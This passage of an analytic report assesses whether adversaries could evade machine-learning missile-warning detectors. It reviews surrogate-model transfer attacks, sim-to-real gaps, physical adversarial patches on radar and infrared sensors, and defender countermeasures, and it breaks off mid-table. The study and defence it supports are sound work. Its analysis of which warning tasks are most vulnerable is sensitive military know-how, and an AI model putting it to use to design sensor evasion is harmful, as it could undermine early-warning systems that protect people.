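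Between 2022 and 2024, the published success rate for making a commercial service return an attacker's chosen label rose from under 10 percent, on average, to as much as 92 percent. Part of this increase reflects better attacks. Another part comes from differences in measurement, because Mao and colleagues averaged over many weak settings and ignored low-confidence labels. The companies may also have changed their models between the tests, so the figures do not describe the services as they are now.

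A surrogate builder can approximate the training data of commercial services more easily than that of a warning system. Commercial services learn from photographs of everyday things, and an outsider can collect similar photographs in any quantity. The defender's archive of infrared recordings has no public equivalent.

### From photographs to missile signatures

Image benchmarks are useful for testing general claims about learned models. On photographs, attacks can transfer even when the attacker lacks the target's training data, and a company's secrecy about its model is not enough protection. A defender therefore has no good reason to assume otherwise for missile signatures.

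Success rates depend on the kind of input. The networks in the 2026 benchmark take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. Katzir and Elovici cite a proof that a classifier's susceptibility to adversarial examples grows with the square root of the number of inputs. If that rule carried over exactly, a detector that used 100 physical measurements would be almost 40 times less susceptible than such a network. Real models will not follow the rule exactly, but it suggests that success rates measured on large photographs could greatly overstate the risk for a detector with few inputs.

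Attackers can also alter photographs more freely than malware or missiles, which still have to work afterwards. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) adds that some features of a program are much easier to change than others, unlike pixels, which are all equally easy to change.

Every benchmark in this section relies on the notion of a small change, which is also hard to apply to rocket plumes. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether replacing an instruction to write a file with one to read it would count as small, and there is no obvious answer. A limit of 16 steps out of 255 has no natural equivalent for a plume. Of two changes with the same numerical size, one could need a minor adjustment and the other a new motor.

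Every model in the overlap experiments also learned from real photographs with labels that people could check by looking, a kind of data that missile warning lacks. None of the experiments trained the surrogate and the target on separate simulations of the same objects, which is the comparison needed for the shared-code argument.

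## Do detectors trained on similar simulations share the same weaknesses?

Two detectors trained on data from the same simulation code can share a weakness because both learned from the same errors in the code. This gives an adversary a reason to expect evasion to transfer between them, one that doesn't apply to detectors trained on ordinary photographs. But it holds only for errors the defender hasn't corrected. In the closest published experiment, which used radar images of vehicles, attack success rates fell by between a quarter and two-thirds when the surrogate was trained on simulated images and the targets on measured ones.

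### The shared-error argument

Every simulation code leaves something out. Suppose a code omits an effect, f, that real sensors record in some launches and in many harmless events. A detector trained on simulated launches and real recordings of harmless events would wrongly learn that f is a sign of a harmless event, because f appears only in the recordings. An adversary whose code has the same omission would find this cue in its surrogate, add f to a launch and expect the defender's detector to miss it.

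In this invented example, a detector adds two weighted measurements, a and f, and flags any event that scores 4 or more. Measurement a is a true sign of a launch. The launch has a = 3 and f = 0, and the adversary adds one unit of f.

| Detector | Weight on a | Weight on f | Unaltered launch | Launch with f added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, simulated launches only | 2 | −3 | 6, flagged | 3, missed |
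| Defender's, simulated launches only | 2 | −2.5 | 6, flagged | 3.5, missed |
| Defender's, with a few recorded launches | 2 | −0.5 | 6, flagged | 5.5, flagged |
| Defender's, with many recorded launches | 2 | +1 | 6, flagged | 7, flagged |

Recorded launches weaken the false cue because some of them show f. In the last row, f is more common in launches than in harmless events, so the weight changes sign. A change chosen using the surrogate then makes the launch more conspicuous.

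A defender would probably notice a false cue of this kind if it affected single launches, because its detector would give low scores to recorded launches that show f. A false cue could more easily go unnoticed in events that have only been simulated, such as a large salvo. The shared-error argument is therefore strongest where the defender depends most on simulation.

Both codes also have to contain the same omission. Code that an adversary writes from textbook physics would share any gap in the textbook, but not the defender's programming shortcuts.

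### Infrared ships

A study of infrared ship detection shows how much a little extra data can change what a detector learns from simulation. Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition*, wanted to train a detector for anti-ship missiles without any real infrared images. They simulated 972,000 images of ten classes of ship from different angles and distances, using MODTRAN to model the atmosphere. They tested the detector on a real infrared video of one navy frigate near a cluttered coast.

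The table gives the best F-score for each of three versions of the training data. The F-score combines the share of detections that are correct (precision) with the share of ships found (recall), and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Training data | F-score on the real video |
|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 0.42 |
| Simulated images and 8,343 ordinary photographs of ships | 0.50 |
| Simulated images and the same photographs, altered to resemble infrared | 0.96 |

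The 99 percent precision and 93 percent recall reported in the paper's abstract are for the third version. On the training data, all three versions had average precision above 98 percent and recall above 92 percent. A developer who tested only on simulated images could not have told the poor detector from the good one.

These detectors shared almost a million training images and still behaved very differently on real data, which is a difficulty for an adversary. An outsider who copied the simulated images exactly but did not know about the photographs would have built the first detector as a surrogate for the third.

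The evidence is thin in other ways. The researchers had one video of one ship and reported the highest score each version reached on it. The scoring ignored whether the detector named the right kind of ship. The researchers also did not try to fool any of the detectors.

### Radar images of vehicles

Radar researchers have measured the simulation-to-real gap more thoroughly. They use synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes from a moving radar into an image of the ground. The main public collection, MSTAR, contains measured images of military vehicles. The Air Force Research Laboratory released a second collection, SAMPLE, in 2019. It pairs 1,345 measured images with simulated images of the same vehicles at the same angles.

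In 2021, researchers who trained only on SAMPLE's simulated images recognized almost 95 percent of the measured ones. This overstates how well the approach works in practice, because the simulations used 3D models of the exact vehicles the radar had imaged, and SAMPLE's developers had shifted the measured images to center each vehicle exactly as in the matching simulated image, as *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out. The images also cover less than a quarter of the full circle of viewing directions. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell to 66 percent in a slightly less favorable test.

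Camus and colleagues also directly compared two codes from the French company Scalian DS that approximate radio waves in broadly the same way. MOCEM searches a vehicle's shape for a few typical kinds of reflecting surface and calculates each one's echo with a formula, while Salsa traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle. The researchers gave both codes the same 3D models, taken from the internet, used the same training method, and tested the resulting recognizers on measured MSTAR images.

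| Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM | 80.58% |
| Salsa | 86.35% |
| Both | 87.91% |

The choice of code alone therefore changed accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. The paper does not report whether the two recognizers failed on the same images, which matters more for the shared-error argument. Based on the accuracy figures, exactly one recognizer would be wrong on about 6 percent of the images if the errors overlapped as much as possible, and on about 33 percent if they did not overlap at all.

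Combining the codes helped a little, so some errors probably differed between codes. But most errors remained, which suggests that they came from something the codes had in common, such as the 3D models, or from vehicles that are hard to tell apart. The combined recognizer mistook one in five images of the T-72 tank for the similar T-62.

### Cues in the background

Simulated backgrounds are a likely source of false cues. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that the ground around each simulated vehicle in SAMPLE is a uniform rough surface whose brightness and graininess differ noticeably from those in the measured images.

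This matters because radar recognizers rely heavily on the background. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used heatmaps to show which image regions influenced a network's decision, and these were concentrated on the ground around the vehicle, not the vehicle. Earlier work had traced this reliance to biased data, in which the ground happens to differ between classes. Heatmaps are only a rough guide to how a network decides, but the finding is plausible. The researchers split a single collection at random into training and test images, so a recognizer that relied on the ground would still do well on the test. Theirs scored between 96 and almost 100 percent.

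Measured data, like simulated data, can teach a detector false cues. If the defender trains on its own recordings, its detector may learn peculiarities of the scenes in them. An adversary with only the simulator would not know what these weaknesses were. Adding measured data may thus remove a weakness that the defender's detector shares with the surrogate, but introduce one that the surrogate lacks.

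### Attacking measured data from simulated data

*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the surrogate problem. The researchers, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, argued that earlier radar studies were unrealistic because those studies let the attacker use the target itself or its measured training data, so they gave their attacker only simulated images.

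They trained eleven target networks on SAMPLE's measured images and several surrogates on its simulated ones. For each vehicle, they calculated an alteration on the simulated image and added it to the matching measured image. No pixel could change by more than 16 steps out of 255, the limit used in the image benchmarks. The table gives the average attack success rate for a basic attack with three surrogate designs.

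| Surrogate design | Trained on measured images | Trained on simulated images | Simulated images, then tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.6% | 17.6% | 46.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.4% | 39.0% | 52.7% |

Random noise within the same limit fooled the targets less than 0.2 percent of the time, so even attacks designed on the weakest surrogate exploited something the targets responded to.

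The last column shows how much an attacker can recover without measured data. The researchers tuned each surrogate so that its gradient changed less when they added noise to the simulated images, which also made it smoother. This closed most of the gap for the basic attack. With a stronger attack, the tuned ResNet-18 surrogate reached 56 percent, compared with 79 percent for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on measured images.

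The surrogates that best recognized real vehicles did not produce the attacks that transferred best. Adding noise to the training images of the ResNet-18 surrogate raised its accuracy on measured images from 66 to 91 percent but lowered its attack success rate from 25 to 18 percent. A tuned version had an accuracy of only 47 percent but a success rate of 45 percent. An adversary could test its surrogate on recordings of its own launches, but how well the surrogate detects them is a poor guide to whether evasion would transfer.

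The experiment helped the attacker in several ways. The simulated vehicles were models of the real ones at matching angles, and the attacker knew the ten classes. Transfer weakened when the researchers trained the surrogates and targets on different random subsets, each containing 70 percent of the data. Blurring the simulated images or making them grainier had little effect, so the researchers suggested that the vehicle's reflecting structure matters most. This is consistent with the dispute over glider heat, in which much of the error came from the description of the vehicle.

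The results are also harder to interpret because the researchers apparently attacked the targets on the same measured images the targets had learned from. This could have made the targets easier or harder to fool than they would be on new images.

The experiment also doesn't test the shared-error argument, because the targets never saw simulated data and so could not have learned a simulator's mistakes. The results measure transfer from simulated to measured data, and any benefit from a shared code would be additional. A defender that trains on both simulated and measured launches might be easier to attack than these targets, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

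### The comparison with particle physics

Particle physicists similarly rely on shared simulations, and they publish the problems they find. Proton collisions in the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, often produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. A classifier called a tagger estimates what kind of particle started a jet. Real jets are not labeled, so physicists train taggers on simulated events from a few widely used programs, including Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa. These programs rest on the same theory but use different approximations. For example, Pythia uses a string-based model for the stage at which quarks and gluons form observable particles, while Herwig uses a cluster-based one.

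Particle physicists use attack methods to find out how badly an undetected simulation error could mislead them, although no adversary tampers with their collisions. In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) imagined a demon that alters each jet before the detector records it. The demon could change a particle's momentum by at most about 1 percent and its direction by a similarly small amount. These changes reduced the expected statistical strength of a discovery by about 30 percent.

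The loss was about the same for a network that used roughly 200 numbers per jet and for one that reduced each jet to four physical quantities. With a cutoff chosen on unaltered simulations, the four-quantity network would have been worse than no classifier. Using few measurements may make a detector harder to fool, but this result shows that it doesn't guarantee robustness.

Later studies made the changes more realistic. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) limited its changes to the size of the usual disagreement between simulated and real data. At a setting that wrongly accepts 1 percent of light jets, the share of bottom-quark jets that the tagger found fell from 73 to 60 percent. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (Flek, Jungs and colleagues, 2026) kept each change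 within measurement uncertainty and required the overall distributions to look normal. These changes altered 2 to 3 percent of decisions on three tasks. Classifiers built from simple cutoffs were much less sensitive.

These were all white-box tests. Stein and colleagues note that inputs designed to confuse one model do not necessarily confuse another, and they made a separate set for each model. Their results therefore show that a small simulation error can hurt a classifier, but they don't show that it would hurt two classifiers in the same way.

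Tests across simulators are more informative about shared weaknesses. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) examined taggers trained on Pythia simulations to separate quark jets from gluon jets, and all of them did worse on jets from Herwig, another simulator. They included two neural networks and a short formula found by computer search. The formula did about as well as the networks on Herwig, and most of its drop in performance came from shifts in its input quantities. Very different models thus depended on features that the two programs simulate differently. This is good evidence that models can learn the errors of the code that generated their training data, although average scores do not show whether the models failed on the same jets.

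The loss can also be small. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) reports how a tagger from ATLAS, one of the collider's large experiments, performed on events from other simulation programs. When Herwig replaced the usual program for the later stages of an event, the tagger found 98.4 to 99.0 percent as many bottom-quark jets as before. With Sherpa, it found 99.2 to 99.6 percent as many. The tagger didn't depend on the simulator any more than its predecessor did, although it was far more complex.

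The difference between the two tasks may explain the contrast. Particles that contain a bottom quark travel a measurable distance before they decay, which gives the tagger a robust physical sign, while quark and gluon jets differ in subtler ways. Detecting one bright plume is probably more like finding bottom quarks, and telling an unusual launch from an unusual harmless event may be more like separating quark jets from gluon jets.

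### What a direct test would need

There seems to be no published experiment in which two parties train models on the same simulator, one attacks the other's hidden detector, and the result is judged on a third set of measured data. Peng and colleagues tested an attack without a shared simulator, Camus and colleagues used two simulators without an attacker, and the physicists attacked only models they could inspect.

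Researchers could run such a test on public vehicle images. One team would train detectors on simulated images, with measured images making up 0%, 10% or 50% of the training set. A second team would get the simulator, but not the detectors, the labels or the first team's 3D models, and would produce its altered inputs before seeing any results. A referee would then apply the alterations to measured images that neither team had used, and count only the errors that matter, such as labeling a vehicle as empty ground.

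The test would need three comparisons:

- a surrogate trained with a different simulator, to show how much the shared code adds;
- a surrogate trained on the defender's own data, to show the most that an attacker could hope for;
- random changes of the same size, to show how often the detector fails anyway.

If surrogates trained on data from the shared simulator and from a different one did equally well, the shared code would have contributed nothing, and any transfer would have come from the objects themselves. Each team would also have to train many detectors to average out the effect of random starting weights.

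Particle physicists could run a version of this with fewer resources. *The Pareto Frontier of Resilient Jet Tagging* (2025) describes taggers trained on Pythia and tested on Herwig, partly with event samples that anyone can download. Physicists could train a hidden tagger on Pythia events mixed with a varying share of Herwig events, which would stand in for measured data, and give the attacker only Pythia.

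### What the defender can do

A defender can vary the simulator's settings so that a false cue becomes unreliable. For each round of training, Camus and colleagues randomly changed the image resolution, background, sensor noise and vehicle position, and removed some of the vehicle's brightest points. But this works only for what the code already represents. In the invented example, the code has no setting for f, so varying the settings would never make f appear in a simulated launch.

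Mixing codes helps with errors specific to one code, as the 1.6-point gain from combining MOCEM and Salsa suggests, but not with errors the codes share. Physicists learn which approximations matter by swapping one part of a program at a time. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) describes how ATLAS does this for two stages of jet formation, and reports that such modeling choices are the largest theoretical uncertainty in its tagger's performance. A defender could use the same method to learn which simplifications its detector depends on.

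A defender with recordings can also correct the code itself. *A method for correcting the substructure of multiprong jets* (2025) adjusts simulated jets by giving some more weight than others. It tests the method by making Pythia's jets resemble Herwig's. A warning detector trained on corrected launches would learn from a simulator the adversary does not have, even if both sides started with the same program.

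Adversarial training is less suited to this problem because it protects against small changes to simulated events, whereas an effect missing from the simulation can shift every event at once. It reduced the damage to Stein and colleagues' tagger from 21 to 8.2 percent on one task, with almost no loss of performance on unaltered jets, while Flek and colleagues found that it reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training* (2023), a follow-up to Stein and colleagues' work, acknowledges that such methods can hardly deal with errors that depend on the choice of simulator.

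The defender must also decide how to use its measured data, since any launch recording used for training is unavailable for testing. Camus and colleagues concluded that measured images seem more useful for adjusting the simulation and checking the recognizer than for training it. The ship study supports keeping some for testing, since only the real video exposed the weak detectors. The test data should differ from the data the defender used to adjust its code, or the test will be too easy, as SAMPLE's was.

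No recordings of a large salvo exist to hold out for testing, so the defender can only check how much its detector's output changes from one simulation code to another. Agreement between codes would not reveal an effect that all of them leave out.

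## Could a real object produce the signature that the surrogate calls for?

An attacker can change any pixel in an image file, but a missile's signature can change only in ways that its propulsion, shape and motion allow. If a surrogate yields an input that would fool the defender's detector, the adversary still has to build a missile that produces this input in flight. Researchers have studied this step with printed patterns on vehicles, heat-altering patches on people and simulated reflectors in radar images. In physical trials, none of which involved a rocket plume, some attacks lost all their effect and others succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

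### The feasible set

An object's feasible set contains every signature it can produce while still doing its job. A missile has to burn a lot of propellant to accelerate, so its feasible set contains no dark launch. The parts of a signature are also linked. Changing the propellant changes the plume's temperature and chemistry together, and with them its brightness at every wavelength and the missile's acceleration.

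The adversary wants the feasible signature that the detector scores lowest. Feasible signatures are a subset of all signatures, so the best feasible attack is no stronger than the best unrestricted attack, and it is usually weaker.

In this invented example, a detector measures two features, x and y, and reports an attack if its score is at least 7. A launch has x = 2 and y = 1. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the adversary can move the signature by a total distance of 1. The table shows the lowest score the adversary can reach against two different detectors.

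| Detector's score | Unaltered launch | Both features can change | Physics fixes x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x + 3y | 11, flagged | 6, missed | 8, flagged |
| 3x + 4y | 10, flagged | 5, missed | 6, missed |

The detector that scores 4x + 3y relies mainly on x, so if the adversary cannot change x, the attack fails even when y is removed completely. The detector that scores 3x + 4y relies mainly on y, so it misses the launch whether or not x is fixed. Physics protects a detector only to the extent that the detector relies on features the adversary cannot change. If the adversary's surrogate scored 3x + 4y and the defender's detector scored 4x + 3y, the surrogate would wrongly predict that a launch with y = 0 evades detection.

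Physical limits can also make a surrogate more useful. In the earlier worked example, the defender's detector had the gradient (3, 4). Suppose the surrogate has (3, −4), with the wrong sign on the second feature. An unrestricted change of size 0.1 designed on the surrogate lowers the detector's loss by 0.14, which makes the launch easier to detect. If the missile cannot physically change the second feature, a change of the same size designed on the surrogate alters only the first. This raises the detector's loss by 0.30, the most that even full knowledge of the detector would allow under that limit. Transfer therefore depends on whether the two models agree about the changes a missile can make, even if they disagree about everything else.

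Something similar may explain a result in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which studied networks that classify overhead images. The researchers limited their alterations to simulated fog. These alterations worked slightly less well than ordinary pixel attacks on the three surrogates used to design them, but they transferred substantially better to five other networks. Fog varies smoothly across an image, which may have kept the attack from exploiting pixel-level peculiarities of the surrogates.

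### What realism costs an attacker

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs and tested them in simulated drone images, on networks that mark which pixels belong to a vehicle. They limited the attacker's choices in steps. At the loosest setting, the attacker could choose every pixel of the decal. They then removed detail too fine for the drone's camera, discouraged abrupt color changes, allowed only a fixed palette and kept the decal close to a reference design.

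With all the limits in place, the attacker controlled 378 values instead of 196,608. Its success rate on a network it had full access to fell from 4.2 to 0.1 percent. In another comparison with a larger decal, the success rate in near-overhead views fell from 55.5 to 22.3 percent, even though the restricted attack had twice as many optimization steps.

The researchers also compared a separate decal for each image with a single decal for all vehicles, heights and placements. The table gives the success rates on 24 images.

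| Decal | Any pixel values | Printable designs only |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one for each image | 100% | 100% |
| One for all situations | 58.3% | 41.7% |

Having to use one decal everywhere weakened the attack more than having to print it did. A missile is similarly constrained, because its builders fix its hardware before launch and that hardware must evade the detector throughout the flight.

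Some realistic limits do little to hinder an attacker. Shrestha and colleagues replaced an idealized palette with colors they had measured from a real printer. The success rate rose on three of the six networks trained to mark a fixed list of object types, but it fell on several other models. This is consistent with the feasible-set argument, because the printer's colors were not a subset of the idealized palette. Random palettes with the same number of colors and similar lightness and vividness gave success rates from 3.5 to 13.6 percent. The number of things an adversary can change is therefore a poor guide to how well it can attack, because much depends on which changes are available.

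### Radar recognizers

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed radar study of this question. It tested whether reflectors, which return a strong radar echo, could make a recognizer misidentify a military vehicle if the attacker did not know the radar's viewing direction. For each of MSTAR's measured images from the 1990s, the researchers calculated the echo that the reflectors would produce from that image's viewing direction and added it to the image.

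The recognizer was AConvNet, a network designed for radar images. The attack fooled it 69.1 percent of the time, averaged over the vehicle classes. Random arrangements visible from the same directions fooled it only 7.4 percent of the time, so most of the effect came from exploiting the network rather than from adding bright spots.

Attacks designed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet, an older network built for photographs, 76.9 percent of the time, a higher rate than on AConvNet itself. Attacks designed on the other networks were less effective on networks they weren't designed for, and MobileNetV2, a compact network, was consistently the hardest to fool. The 76.9 percent is therefore a favorable case rather than a typical transfer rate.

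Lemeire and colleagues simulated the attack and did not place reflectors on a vehicle outdoors. They report that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on an imaging radar. Their simulation left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. They also had to assume how bright a reflector would look next to the vehicle, because MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale.

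All five networks trained on the same collection, and the researchers designed and tested the attacks partly on images from the training set. In earlier tests by Peng and colleagues, success rates fell when the surrogate learned from simulated images, which suggests that an attacker without the measured images would do worse. The researchers also counted an attack as a success if the recognizer misidentified one vehicle as another, a kind of error that would rarely silence a missile alarm.

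Knowing the viewing direction made a large difference. In a separate test with a simpler arrangement, the attack succeeded up to 99.2 percent of the time when the attacker knew the direction exactly. The rate was 47.3 percent when the attacker's estimate could be off by up to 45 degrees.

An attack with few adjustable features can still be strong. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 radar study found that standard pixel attacks with full knowledge of the target fooled eight networks trained on MSTAR about 70 to 73 percent of the time on average. Lemeire and colleagues' attack did about as well with only a few adjustable values, although the two studies used different networks and limits. A reflector makes a large change to a small part of the image, whereas pixel attacks may make small changes throughout it.

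Other radar studies in 2026 also simulated the attack itself. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, report an average transfer rate 10.36 percent higher than that of the best earlier method across nine networks that classify radar signals. They simulated the receiver and transmitted nothing through the air. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) describes laboratory measurements of ten objects and signals from a second radar acting as the attacker. The researchers then simulated the attacks on these measurements.

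### Infrared detectors

Infrared tests have produced stronger physical results. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), researchers attached patches to people and vehicles to change the heat pattern that a camera recorded. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against a pedestrian detector and a vehicle detector, across different angles, distances and scenes. This is good evidence that a real object can evade a learned infrared detector.

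But success varies widely between detectors. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), another study of patches that people wear, digitally tested a pattern designed for each pairing of a detector with an image collection. Success rates ranged from about 20 percent to 97 percent across the pairings. An adversary that tested its pattern on a single surrogate could have concluded that such detectors were mostly resistant or highly vulnerable, depending on which surrogate it used.

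People and parked vehicles are also much easier to disguise than a plume. They are often only somewhat warmer or cooler than their surroundings, so a patch can change much of that difference. A plume is far hotter than its surroundings, and nothing can be attached to it because it is moving gas.

*Study of Adversarial Machine Learning with Infrared Examples for Surveillance Applications* (2020) reports that an attack cut a network's accuracy on "simulated" infrared images from 49 to 11 percent, but the researchers made those images by turning ordinary color photos from CIFAR-10 gray and adjusting them. A gray photograph records reflected light, not temperature, so the result is weak evidence about heat signatures.

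Researchers often simulate physical patches digitally and treat the result as the most an attacker could achieve. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) justifies this by noting that lighting and posture change in the real world and that attackers have a limited choice of materials. This assumption is reasonable for the average effect of a given pattern, but a digital test may still rank two patterns in the wrong order.

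### From digital images to physical trials

Aerial and satellite cameras are closer to missile warning in one respect, because they see small objects from far away. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) describes patterns that hid aircraft from a detector while covering only a small part of each plane. The researchers added the patterns to the images digitally. They left trials with real planes and tests on other detectors for later work.

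Later teams ran physical trials with vehicles. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, placed some printed patterns on a Jeep's roof and others beside its route, then filmed it with a drone in the California desert. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patterns on and around cars from heights of about 40 and 60 meters. Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed decals on model vehicles. *STROKE* (2026) describes an attack on classifiers of ordinary images and also reports tests on photographs of the altered scene.

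The table compares each team's digital and physical results. The teams measured success differently, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

| Test | Digital result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| *STROKE* | 99% of attacks succeeded | 46% succeeded |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Detection score fell from 0.45 to 0.00 on one image collection | No frame in which the pattern worked |
| Woo and Lee, pattern on the car | Detector's confidence fell by 73% | Fell by 66–80% |
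| Woo and Lee, pattern around the car | Detector's confidence fell by 86% | Fell by 25–57% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | About 12% of attacks succeeded in simulated near-overhead views | None of 21 succeeded |

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale caused their failure. When they shrank the pattern or the image to about 90 percent of its size, the digital attack stopped working altogether. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patterns produced false detections, so printing had not destroyed the effect. But the team had limited time and computing power, and had trained only one of its patterns to tolerate changes of size. A better-funded attacker might have done better, although the team doubted that a pattern could work across a wide range of real conditions.

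In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the pattern around the car reduced the detector's confidence most, but in their street trials the pattern on the car did better and was more consistent. The best digital attack can therefore be the wrong one to build. Results also varied by location. In a car park, the pattern on the car reduced confidence by 25 to 79 percent. The attack was white-box, so a surrogate would have added another source of error.

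The 21 failures in a row in Shrestha and colleagues' trial do not rule out the 12 percent success rate from the simulation, because a run that long would still happen about 5 percent of the time if the true rate were 13.3 percent. One other attack succeeded, on a model vehicle photographed from closer than the simulated range.

Physical attacks on vehicles can also work. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports on a camouflage pattern designed in a driving simulator and applied to a 1:18 scale model car. It succeeded 66 to 73 percent of the time against three groups of models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The rate was lower than in the simulator, partly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. The pattern covered the car, and the researchers could photograph it from close by.

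Distance and viewing angle explain part of the difference between these outcomes. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, the decal succeeded 69.1 percent of the time from heights of 19–30 meters but only 3.6 percent from 50–63 meters. The rate was 28.9 percent when the drone was almost directly overhead and zero when it was more than 60 degrees to the side.

The changes an attacker makes to evade a detector can also be detected themselves. In the article *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten, a data scientist at the investment firm IQT, overlaid ten published patterns on satellite images of aircraft and trained a detector to find the patterns. The detector's F-score was 0.999, but it was tested on the same ten patterns it was trained on, so the result does not show that it would find a new one. A defender that had seen an altered signature once could probably learn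 to recognize it, but an adversary would try to keep the defender from seeing it before a war.

### How a boosting missile differs

The successful physical attacks changed how a fairly cool or dull object looked to a nearby camera. A missile under power is an intense heat source that satellites can detect from tens of thousands of kilometers away, and a long-range missile's engines burn for several minutes. None of the tests above covers this case, so what follows is inferred from physics and from those tests.

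Few harmless events are as bright and long-lasting as a large missile plume and also move like a missile. A detector that relies on these properties therefore has a wide margin for separating launches from harmless events. The thrust a missile needs largely determines these properties, so adjustments that preserve its performance would probably change its brightness only a little. Brightness alone isn't enough to identify a launch, though, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 showed.

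The distance also removes most spatial detail. A plume probably covers no more than a few pixels of a warning satellite's image, so patterns like those on the cars would blur together. That leaves the detector with the source's brightness, how that brightness changes, and the source's path.

A satellite watches a missile's boost for minutes, so an altered plume has to evade the detector over many looks. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of doing so on each look. If the satellite looks 20 times and the outcomes are independent, the plume's chance of evading the detector every time is about 12 percent. Real outcomes are not independent, because a quirk in the plume can persist from look to look. If every look had the same outcome, the chance would stay at 90 percent. But the plume changes as the missile climbs into thinner air and drops its stages, so a quirk that works early in the flight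 may not work later. If the detector caught the missile halfway through its boost, the altered plume would only have delayed the warning.

The missile turns as it climbs, and satellites in different positions see it from different sides. The adversary can calculate these angles from public orbits, an advantage Lemeire and colleagues' attacker lacked, but it still has to make one missile work from all of them. Requirements of this kind weakened the vehicle decals most.

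The parts of a plume's signature are linked, so an adversary cannot freely lower its brightness at one wavelength without affecting others. A change that exploits a quirk at one wavelength may make the plume more conspicuous at another. Changing the plume would also do little to hide the missile from radar.

These advantages help only if the detector uses the extra information. A classifier that judged single images at one wavelength would gain nothing from other images or wavelengths. Each added measurement could also lead a learned detector to rely on a false cue, although the missile could exploit only the cues that its hardware can alter.

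### Where physics protects less

Dim objects exceed the detection threshold by a much smaller margin. Once the engines stop, an infrared sensor can detect only the heat of the vehicle's body, and some glide vehicles may be near the detection limit of older satellites. A small change in brightness can then determine whether the sensor registers the object. Much of this vulnerability comes from the weak signal, so an adversary might exploit it without a surrogate.

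Identifying a missile's type is harder than detecting its launch. Rockets with similar motors produce similar plumes, so realistic signatures may lie close to the boundary between two types, and a small feasible change could move a signature across it. Such an error could mislead officers about the missile's range or purpose, but its path would still show where it came from and roughly where it is going.

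Telling warheads from decoys is probably the least protected task. In space there is almost no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so motion reveals much less than it does during boost. The adversary also designs both the warhead and the decoys, so it can produce a much wider range of signatures than a rocket motor allows. A learned classifier for this task could be more vulnerable to signatures designed on a surrogate. An error would matter mainly to missile defense, which has to choose what to intercept, because warning satellites would already have had the whole boost phase to report the launch.

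## Could an adversary rely on evasion it cannot test?

Even if evasions designed on a surrogate would transfer to the defender's detector, the adversary might have no way of finding out. Richards and colleagues describe such an attacker, which can send altered inputs but never sees how the target responds. It has only one chance, because a failed attack alerts the defender, who can then change the detector or react in some other way that hurts the attacker. It also has a minimum success rate, below which attacking is not worthwhile.

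An attacker that cannot test its evasion on the real detector has to plan for the low end of the range of outcomes. Suppose it needs to succeed at least half the time, and tests on five different surrogates give success rates of 90, 80, 70, 50 and 20 percent. It cannot rely on the 62 percent average, because the secret detector might resemble the fifth surrogate, and the attacker would find that out only by attacking.

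### Two calculations with invented numbers

Four of the five conditions for success concern the world, and the fifth concerns what the adversary can know about it. The four are access to similar simulation codes, a surrogate close to the defender's detector, transfer, and a missile that can produce the altered signature. Suppose their chances of holding are 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is:

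0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.14

Because the conditions are linked, the true figure is probably higher than 0.14, but it could not exceed 0.5, the chance of the least likely condition.

All four inputs are guesses, and their errors compound. If each could be off by 0.2 in either direction, the result could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.44, and an attacker that planned on the low end would put its chances at 3 percent.

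Suppose the evasion gives each missile a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, and the adversary launches 50 missiles. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 50 escape is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. On average, the defender would detect five.

But 50 missiles of one design would face the same detector, which either has the weakness or doesn't, so their outcomes would tend to be correlated. In every row of the table, a missile's average chance of escaping is 90 percent.

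| How the outcomes are linked | Chance that the defender detects no missile | Chance that it detects at most five |
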